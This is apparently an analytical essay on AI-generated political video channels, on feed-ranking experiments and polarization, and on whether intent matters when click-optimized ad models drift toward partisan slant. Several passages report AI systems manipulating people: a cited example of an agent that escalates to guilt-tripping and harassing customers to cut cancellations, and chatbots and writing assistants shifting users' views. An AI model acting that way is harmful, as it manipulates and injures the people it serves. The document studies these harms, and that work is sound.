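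He told the reporters in Urdu that his English was poor and that he hadn't looked at what the videos said. This is technically possible. A tutorial he had learned from shows someone asking Gemini for trending news, pasting its summary into an AI video editor and having ChatGPT make the thumbnail, and none of these steps requires the person to understand the result. But he also copied videos and pictures from other accounts, and the reporters thought it unlikely that he had missed so many visual clues.

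His actions after the reporters told him are more informative than his memory of what he knew before. He thanked them, promised to delete the posts and removed many of them from Facebook. But many offensive posts stayed on his Instagram account until Meta, Instagram's owner, took the account down. He may have been partly unaware at first, but he said he knew he was getting views and wanted nothing else, which fits indifference better. He is very unlikely to have wanted to turn British people against Muslims.

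### Channels whose operators are unknown

In August 2026, before Tani traced the ghost creators, Semafor reported on AI news channels that said states run by Democrats were collapsing. One claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and Trump reposted two of its clips. Others announced that Ford and General Motors were closing factories in the state, where neither company has had a factory for decades. New York Reports, the channel that Felmon joined, combined a story about a bank branch closing in Iowa with one about a new office in Florida to suggest that Wells Fargo was leaving California. The video had nearly 300,000 views.

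YouTube removed several of these channels as spam, but Semafor could not establish who ran them. People close to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suspected a foreign power, and Riddance's researchers suspected a political organization. The researchers later traced one network to Chan, and the evidence suggested that a business ran it instead. This shows that informed observers can mistake a commercial operation for a political one when they judge from the content alone, though it doesn't identify the owners of the other channels.

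In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) of Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, found more than 300 accounts, channels and other outlets that used AI-generated experts or deepfakes of real commentators. Much of the discussion was factual and unbiased, but anti-Western and pro-Chinese commentary recurred. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they were connected.

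One AI persona appeared on 154 channels, often to discuss gold, silver and investment, which suggests that at least some operators wanted views to make money. The pro-Chinese material could come from a state, or from somebody who had noticed that videos about American decline do well. Since either explanation fits the videos, and different operators may have had different motives, these cases are best left unclassified.

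Signs of coordination don't show whether an operator is commercial or working for a state. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) calls a group of more than 29 accounts with AI-generated geopolitical videos a coordinated influence operation. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found similar behaviour on 26 channels but gave more weight to engagement as a motive. Several of these channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then turned to Ukraine together, and some later moved to Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which subjects attract the most interest. A state with changing priorities might do the same, and both kinds of operator would save money by sharing scripts.

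### Signs of a commercial or political motive

Publishing for both sides suggests a commercial motive, but publishing for only one is much weaker evidence of a political motive, because an operator who only wants views can also end up on one side. Suppose an operator starts ten channels that attack Trump and ten that attack Democrats, and closes the least popular ones each month. If older conservatives watch more of these videos, every surviving channel may attack Democrats. Those channels would look like a political campaign to an investigator, who would learn more from the ones the operator closed.

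Tani mentions the 2016 election as a precedent. That year, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran pro-Trump websites for advertising money. Some told BuzzFeed News that they had also tried content for supporters of the left-wing candidate Bernie Sanders, but that it did less well on Facebook. The Veles sites mostly copied or adapted articles written by Americans, whereas Sam and Chan could produce new material for whichever audience responded.

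An operation's sources of revenue help show whether it could be run for profit. Tani estimates that a small company with the ghost creators' audience could earn tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, easily enough to pay presenters $26 a video. But an operator that earns money from advertisements may still have a political aim, since openly partisan outlets sell them too. Its choices when politics and money conflict are better evidence of its motives. An operator that keeps attacking the same party at a loss probably has a political aim. Outsiders can seldom check this because they don't see the operator's finances. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos it studied but could not tell whether the channels received any of the money.

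If a campaign had paid for the ghost creators, their videos would have been classified as intended persuasion, whatever Chan thought of Mamdani. People who work on the same video can have different motives. George regarded the videos as advertising work, while Kareem Maize, who played Omar, told Tani that his channels expressed his own political views and called himself a libertarian socialist.

The same production methods would suit a political campaign, and an account built to make money could later be used for politics. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, warned The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this kind of moneymaking scheme could turn into information warfare. An account's original commercial motive is therefore weak evidence of what a later owner or client will want.

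### How typical these cases are

Reporters chose these cases because they were striking. A Muslim who profits from anti-Muslim videos is more newsworthy than a thousand people who make AI videos about cats. The operators who could be questioned described their own motives, and did so after they had been exposed or had already stopped.

Most of the known cases involve attacks on the left, and some are from outside the United States. The Guardian (2025) reported that more than 150 YouTube channels had published videos against Britain's Labour Party, with almost 1.2 billion views in a year, and described the people behind them as opportunists. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, found 73 TikTok accounts that apparently did the same for money. Right-leaning audiences may respond more to this material. Detection could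 also be uneven, since a politician whose staff searched less for such videos would seem to have fewer attackers. Newsom's office does search for them, and says it has worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts that the company then removed.

Politics also seems to be a small part of what commercial operators make with AI. An analysis reported in *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say* (Bharadia, 2025) found that nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-generated videos, such as a baby climbing into a space rocket and soap operas about cats. Indicator found 26 channels that used false claims and AI-generated material to profit from the trial of the musician Sean Combs. One of them was called Pak Gov Update, so a political name doesn't guarantee political content. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports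 that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, about a hundred times the ghost creators' total.

Nobody has published a count of all commercial AI channels by subject, so these cases can't show how often the pursuit of views leads to politics. If 30 of 1,000 operators published partisan videos, that could mean politics pays unusually well, or that 30 people happened to try it. A researcher would need to follow a large sample of new channels from the start and record which subjects each one tried, dropped and kept. If operators moved into politics more often than out of it, and did so after their political videos outperformed the rest, that would be good evidence that they moved because those videos did better.

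The view counts are weak evidence of influence because they don't show whether any viewers changed their minds. They also include repeat viewings, which Sam deliberately provoked, and views from people who watched in order to object. DFRLab's total of 1.8 billion covers the whole life of the 26 channels it counted, one of which dates from 2007, so some of those views may predate the AI-generated videos.

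## Whether the exposure changes political attitudes

Researchers test whether a feed changes people's politics by randomly assigning them different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Ranking greatly changes what people see. In some experiments it also slightly changes their opinions or how they feel about the other political side, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it changes how they vote.

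### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

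After three days with ordinary feeds, one group spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed, and another spent the week with extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

| Change in the feed | Hostile posts seen, compared with control | Warmth toward the other party (0–100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
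| Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer | 2.1 degrees warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | 23% more | 2.5 degrees colder | 0.2 to 4.8 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimate. But chance is a less likely explanation because feelings moved in the predicted directions in two separate experiments. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since about three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

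Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the two-point improvement with three years of change in the US population. This makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the national trend is slow, at only about two points on a 100-point scale over three years.

The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed. The final survey found no clear difference in emotions, but it used a coarser five-point scale and relied on people's memory of the whole week.

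Removing hostile posts seems to have hurt the platform slightly as a business. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. A platform that optimizes viewing time would therefore have a reason to keep hostile posts, while one that optimizes reactions per post might not.

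Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts as a whole got more than non-political ones. X's ranking could therefore increase hostility just by promoting political posts. The analysis was exploratory, and its result fits poorly with the evidence that posts mentioning political opponents are shared more.

### Six months on three platforms

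A larger experiment tested whether a less divisive feed would still have an effect after months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from 95 outlets.

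Averaged over the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. There was no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

The polarization result needs to be replicated, because polarization was one of ten main outcomes, three of which changed significantly, and the final survey had only 3,739 responses. The effect might have been larger if the extension had also changed participants' feeds on their phones, but it worked only in desktop browsers.

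Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The rise on X seems to contradict the fall that Piccardi and colleagues found, possibly because they only moved posts, while several of the newer rankings replaced posts with other content. Users may not have liked the replacements, since reports of good experiences on social media fell slightly, mainly among people who received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

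### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both of those experiments tested feeds that researchers had designed, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X used in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

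Switching it on moved opinions to the right.

| People who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to X's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities in line with Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

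A combined index of opinions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), and engagement rose by 0.14. Seven weeks of ranked posts produced no detectable change in party loyalty or affective polarization (dislike of political opponents), although in the Twitter audit, tweets chosen by the ranking made people feel worse about their opponents immediately after reading them.

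The effects on opinion seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. X's ranking increased conservative posts from 14.6% of the feed to 17.1%, but it reduced posts from news organizations much more, from 26.7% to 11.3%. The experiment can't show whether people's views shifted because they saw more from conservative activists, because they saw less conventional news, or both.

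The study also does not show whether the effect was a by-product of pursuing engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with ranking for engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the results may depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. They also cite an earlier study that found the ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

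### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back to the left. If turning the ranked feed off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the opinion index would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. It rose by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, who would still appear in the chronological feed after a user switched the algorithm off. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among people assigned to the ranked feed than among people who had never switched.

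This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and such people may react differently to new content. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality differences could still contribute.

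### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (Guess and colleagues, 2023). According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

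*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports another of these experiments, with 23,377 users. The experiment reduced content from sources that shared a user's politics by about a third. Users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

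Stray and colleagues report that other experiments in the series removed reshared posts or political ads, and that this didn't affect attitudes either. If removing all political ads has no detectable effect, a single partisan jacket ad is unlikely to change many minds. The comparison isn't exact, though, because people may be less guarded when they think they are only looking at a jacket.

| Experiment | Platform and year | What changed | Feelings about the other side |
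|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Far fewer hostile posts, or somewhat more | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | More constructive posts or news | Party gap 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | No clear change |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | No clear change |
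| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | Facebook, 2020 | A third less from the user's own side | No clear change |

The length of the experiments explains little of this pattern, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a single week of changed feeds. What the researchers changed probably matters more, since the experiments that shifted feelings about the other side selected posts by their content. Switching to a chronological feed is a much less direct way to reduce hostility, because people still see hostile posts from accounts they follow. In the Twitter audit, political tweets in the ranked feed were only about a fifth more likely to be hostile than those in the chronological feed.

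However, the dose can't be the whole explanation. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a 23% increase in hostile posts was enough to make people colder toward the other party, and the difference in the Twitter audit was of similar size. The posts added in the experiment may have had a stronger effect because they scored higher for hostility and agreed with each reader's politics. The confidence intervals were also wide, so the true effect of adding those posts may have been much smaller than the estimate.

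Facebook also had less political content to change than X. Political information and news were only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, while about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so their estimate doesn't apply to people who see less political content than that.

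The timing of the experiments also matters. Many people may already have made up their minds near the end of the 2020 campaign. The 2024 experiment on hostile posts began around the attempted assassination of Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal, when feelings may have been easier to change. X's ranking, ownership and users had also changed since 2020. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted by Beckwith in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, warn that findings about one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform a few years later.

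### Thinking that other people are hostile

A feed can make its users think others are more hostile without making the users themselves more hostile. Brady and colleagues (2026) tested this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

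The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57% increase after the election for political posts alone. People with the engagement feed came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly differently.

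Although they saw more toxic posts, they also underestimated how acceptable others in their network found such posts. The researchers had not expected this. Brady suggested that toxic posts often attract angry objections, which make a network look less tolerant of them than it is.

Hardly any participants engaged with hostile or toxic content. A small group of users wrote most of it and posted most of the reactions that made it popular. This fits the model of Germano and colleagues. An engagement-ranked feed can therefore be full of outrage even if the typical user never engages with it.

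The alternative ranking showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Descriptions of how it worked differ. According to Northwestern University, it demoted very frequent posters and also made toxic posts less likely to appear. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the influence of overamplified accounts and did not judge content. If Kellogg Insight is right, a platform could reduce hostility without deciding which posts are hostile. The test had limits, since Bluesky's users lean left and people can enjoy a feed more without spending more time on it.

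Engagement ranking may also affect factual beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that Burton and colleagues found a personalized engagement algorithm made participants' beliefs more polarized and less accurate. Burton added that such feeds can still feel informative, so users' satisfaction is a poor check on accuracy.

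### Votes

Changes in opinion don't translate directly into votes. People who switched on X's algorithm adopted more conservative views on several issues without becoming more Republican. The closest experimental evidence on votes comes from a study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, that paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Those who deactivated reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

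Experiments of the size described here could easily miss an effect that matters in a close election. If a feed moved one party's share of the vote from 50% to 50.5%, a simple comparison would need about 157,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce that number considerably, but the experiment would probably still need far more people than the 1,256 in Piccardi and colleagues' study. The lack of a proven effect on votes is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

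### When AI writes the words

Feed experiments change which human-written posts people see, but AI-written text can also reach people while they are using a tool for something else. In an early experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed what people wrote, and their opinions in a later survey also moved toward that answer.

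The experiment is relevant to side-effect influence because the participants had asked for help with writing, not for an argument, although the researchers chose the slant. The influence may work differently from an advertisement's, because someone who accepts a suggested sentence has in a sense made the argument themselves.

Chatbots can also change political attitudes. Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people complete political tasks with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those who used a slanted one were more likely to adopt its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

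Potter and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring votes and tested models' default behaviour instead of an added slant. In their experiment, 935 registered voters discussed the US presidential candidates with chatbots that were not instructed to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead in stated voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Because the experiment compared answers before and after the conversation, some people may have shifted because they thought harder about the election or guessed what the researchers were studying. The experiment also measured intentions minutes after the conversation, not actual votes.

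AI rewriting can also make political text more acceptable to the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had language models revise opinion headlines from liberal news media. In the first experiment, the model replaced emotional words with milder ones in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, and 179 Republicans rated the revised headlines. The change had no effect on whether they trusted the headlines or would consider the point of view.

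In the second experiment, the model changed how each headline framed the issue. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions. This suggests that an operator who tries to remove slant by filtering out angry words would miss much of what puts the other side off. But people can trust a headline more without changing their minds about the issue or liking the other party better.

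Feroz and Kunst also had six models simulate the same participants. In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded clearly to the milder words, while real readers did not respond at all. In the second, the simulated effects were mostly in the right direction, but some were too large, and three models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not happen. A company that tested its ads only on simulated readers could therefore misjudge both how much a change of wording matters and whom it offends.

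### Click-optimized text and real readers

None of the experiments described here measured people's political attitudes after they read text from a model trained on clicks. The feed experiments measured real readers' attitudes, but people had written most of the posts. The writing-assistant experiments used AI text, but the researchers had set its slant. Cheng and colleagues showed students articles written by a model trained for engagement and asked how polarizing the articles were, but not whether they had changed the students' views.

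Combining the existing results cannot fill this gap. Even if training makes ads slightly more partisan, and hostile posts make people slightly colder toward their opponents, the ads may not be hostile enough, or seen often enough, to have that effect. Piccardi and colleagues added about 11 hostile posts a day to get a change of 2.5 degrees, whereas the jacket shop's customers might see its ad twice in a month.

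If the effect were 0.03 standard deviations, as Stray and colleagues found, a simple comparison would need roughly 17,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Surveying people beforehand as well could reduce this to about 6,000 if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. A large platform could easily recruit that many people, but it would have to randomize viewers. Meta's test of its ad-writing model randomized advertisers, so the same person could see ads from both groups, and surveying viewers afterwards would not have separated the effects of the two groups' ads.

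## Whether intent should change how influence is judged and tested

Suppose two shops run the same jacket advertisement, which blames Democrats for closed factories. One owner wants to hurt the Democrats, while the other has only looked at the click counts. Customers of both shops read the same words, so any effect on their politics should be the same. People disagree about whether the second owner has done anything wrong, and the answer affects what evaluators should look for.

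### The case for intent

An owner who sets out to damage a political party has chosen that result and deserves more blame than one who only wanted sales. Intent also helps predict what each owner will do next. If attacks on the party stop winning clicks, the software of the owner who wanted sales will drop them, but an owner who wants to damage the party may keep paying for them. Removing the profit would therefore stop only the owner who wanted sales.

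*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that people with a more specific intention about an AI system's output should bear more responsibility for it, but that vague intentions don't excuse anyone. When one model supplies the reward for training another, the output still traces back to human intent, though through more steps. The paper compares this to the way the law assigns responsibility when a child or a domesticated animal causes harm. By this reasoning, the shop owner is responsible for the partisan ad, but less so than a campaign that ordered one.

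Some definitions of manipulation also require intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The second owner intended to influence what people bought, so this definition could cover the sales pitch, but it would not cover a change in political views that nobody intended.

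The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone without intending to manipulate them, by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about the method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. An operator who is indifferent to the political effects of their content fits that description well. A rule based on intent would also be hard to apply because outsiders can rarely establish intent, as Caleb Chan's YouTube channels showed. If the rule covered only intended slant, it would also give operators a reason not to read their own ads.

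### Manipulation that nobody planned

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them increases its reward during training. It has intent, in their sense, if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning how to achieve its objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they hold designers responsible for safety either way.

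Under one definition, by Ashton, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The jacket shop's software observes clicks and benefits from them, but it doesn't measure anyone's politics. Even if it counts as intending the clicks, it does not intend the political change. A recommender that shifts its users' tastes to get more clicks later would come closer to meeting the definition.

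Carroll and colleagues see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but if the definition leaves it out, a harmful message that a system tried once at random could count as manipulation.

The philosopher Michael Klenk replaces the intention to mislead with a lack of concern. By the definition in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if they

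- aim to make a person do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, describes manipulators as indifferent rather than careless, because they often plan very carefully. He also accepts a system's function in place of a human aim. On this view, YouTube's "watch next" recommendations can be manipulative because their function is to keep people watching, whether or not a video gives them any reason to watch it.

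The partisan jacket ad easily fits this definition, but the ad about stitching would too if it had won more clicks, because the software would have chosen it for the same reason. Klenk accepts a similar result for a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and he acknowledges the risk of calling too many AI systems manipulative. Indifference describes how optimized content comes about but doesn't separate partisan ads from harmless ones.

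Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radical accounts she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but still resents the left more after reading them. If manipulation had to be hidden, Marianne would not count as manipulated because she knew what the accounts were doing, and victims could be at fault for failing to notice. Her case also suggests that labelling an ad as optimized for clicks might not remove its political effect.

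### The same harm either way

If the concern is public debate rather than blame, the owner's intent seems irrelevant. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and her colleagues defend an "intention-free" view of manipulation, under which a feature of an algorithm could count as manipulative even if nobody meant it to be. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives an example of unintended harm in which a company tells an AI agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works well, and escalates to harassment. The customers suffer as much as they would if the company had ordered it.

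Pepp and her colleagues raise a difficulty for their own view. In their example, someone triggers a man's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but it would be odd to say the person manipulated him. They hope to revise their account to exclude such cases.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which effects are harmful. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing people's views with what they would have become without the system. But people might have become more partisan anyway, and "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Calling a change in political views harmful is also a political judgement. The effects on attitudes are small enough that detecting them can take thousands of people, so a standard requiring proof of changed minds would rarely apply. Changes in the text are much easier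 to measure.

### What an operator should have foreseen

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) takes a position between these two. AI programs lack human intentions, so laws that require intent could leave nobody liable for what the programs do. Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, train and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. People should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. A shop that would have supervised a human copywriter should therefore supervise its software too.

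It therefore matters what the operator knew or should have known. An operator who never read the winning ad may have been negligent. One who read it, heard from customers that it was partisan and kept running it would be closer to reckless. A standard of reasonable care covers both cases and removes any advantage in not reading the ads.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists foreseeable effects as one basis for attributing intention to an AI system, alongside the intentions of its designers and users.

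*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users can't always foresee what an AI agent will do, since it may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The paper expects negligence to become more relevant as the risks become better known. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented material in legal filings has already become a foreseeable engineering risk. It also notes that a New York court refused to dismiss negligence and product-liability claims over algorithm design against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, though this early ruling did not decide whether ByteDance was liable.

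Partisan drift is harder to foresee than invented legal citations, because the click data conflict and the experiments that trained models for engagement mostly used simulated audiences. A small shop could reasonably be unaware of the risk. A company that trains an ad-writing model on millions of click records has less excuse, because it can check the model before releasing it. If duty depends on foreseeability, developers and platforms bear more of it than their customers do.

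### The case for leaving slant alone

Newspapers catered to their readers' politics long before AI, and most partisan opinion is lawful. Treating the people who like it as victims may also be a mistake, because someone who clicks on an ad that blames Democrats may simply agree with it. Sarah Skwire made a similar objection to a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, which called various sales practices manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of poorer people.

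Rules against slant could also discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin quote Justice Elena Kagan, who explained in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a US Supreme Court case about online threats, that speakers unsure where the legal line falls may censor themselves. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind reduces this risk. Without that requirement, a shop might delete "Bring back American factories" because a regulator could consider it partisan.

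Ayres and Balkin answer that AI programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true of the software, but the shop owner does have liberty to protect and may be afraid to publish what the software writes. Ayres and Balkin partly recognize this, since they would apply the ordinary rules of defamation, with some qualifications, to people who publish a model's output.

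Measuring political slant doesn't forbid it, so a shop that learns its ads have become partisan can still run them. Measurement may even protect the owner's freedom of speech, because an owner who is unaware of the slant did not choose the message. Sending political attacks to people who were looking for a jacket also differs from catering to readers who picked a partisan newspaper. Free speech is therefore a strong argument against penalties for slant but a weak one against testing for it.

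### Means and side effects

According to the *doctrine of double effect*, causing a harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a military target, knowing that some civilians will die, while another bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The doctrine can permit the first bombing but not the second, even if the same number of people die.

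The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out four traditional conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good must be great enough to justify the harm. Many philosophers add that the person must try to minimize the harm, even if that means accepting some loss or risk themselves.

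Selling jackets is harmless in itself, and the second owner doesn't intend any political harm. But if the ad wins clicks by making readers angry at Democrats, the anger is a means to the sale. The owner could reply that the sale needs only a moment's anger, so any lasting dislike is a side effect. Philosophers have no agreed way to decide when a harm is too close to the means to count as a side effect, which they call the *problem of closeness*. An ad that shows hunters and happens to please Republicans would be a clearer case of a side effect.

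The duty to minimize harm is more useful here. Cheng and colleagues found that training for a second goal could reduce slant while keeping much of the gain in engagement. A publisher that knew this and did nothing could hardly claim to have minimized the harm. The doctrine is less useful for judging unaware operators, because it concerns harms that people foresee. Its standard examples also involve deaths, which are very different from a slight effect spread over many readers.

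Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Democrats might therefore be more likely than Republicans to see the jacket ad as a deliberate attack rather than a sales pitch. Investigators who try to infer an operator's intent from its content could make the same mistake.

### Disparate impact

US employment law separates intentional discrimination from discriminatory effects. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral-looking rule that excludes one group disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores for certain jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance.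 The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

A disparate-impact case usually has three stages. The applicants show that a rule has an unequal effect, the employer can defend the rule as necessary for the business, and the applicants can then propose a less harmful alternative that works as well. The same test suits an optimized ad. The jacket shop would have trouble showing that it needs its partisan version, which won more clicks than the stitching version but not more sales.

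Disparate impact is a better model for weighing evidence than for defining the harm. An employer has a list of applicants and a record of whom it hired, but a partisan ad has no comparable group. The people harmed might be Democratic politicians, or readers of both parties who come to dislike each other more. There is also no obvious equivalent of equal hiring rates, since equal numbers of attacks on each party would be balanced but still divisive.

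### What persuasion evaluations can miss

Evaluators usually test political influence by giving a model the goal of changing someone's mind and measuring that person's beliefs before and after. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly gives an AI agent an objective hidden from the user, and uses the shift in the user's beliefs to judge whether a warning interface protects the user.

Such tests can show how persuasive a model is when given that goal, but not what an ad-writing model does when nobody mentions politics. A model might refuse to argue for a party, and so look safe, but still write more partisan jacket ads after training on clicks.

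| | Persuasion evaluation | Side-effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Change someone's mind | Write an ad for a jacket |
| Comparison | Beliefs before and after reading | Ads before and after optimization |
| Measurement | Change in belief | Change in partisan framing |
| Main blind spot | Slant that nobody asked for | Whether the slant changes anyone's mind |

The two tests complement each other. If a side-effect test found that training had made ads more partisan, researchers could then show people both sets of ads and measure their attitudes.

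### Designing a side-effect test

To test for political side effects, an evaluator gives the same product descriptions and prompts to the model before and after training on clicks, and to a control copy trained on shuffled clicks. The evaluator then mixes the ads and removes anything that identifies which version of the model produced them. Raters from both parties judge whether each ad favours the left, the right or neither, and whether it attacks anyone.

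The number of ads needed from each version is roughly

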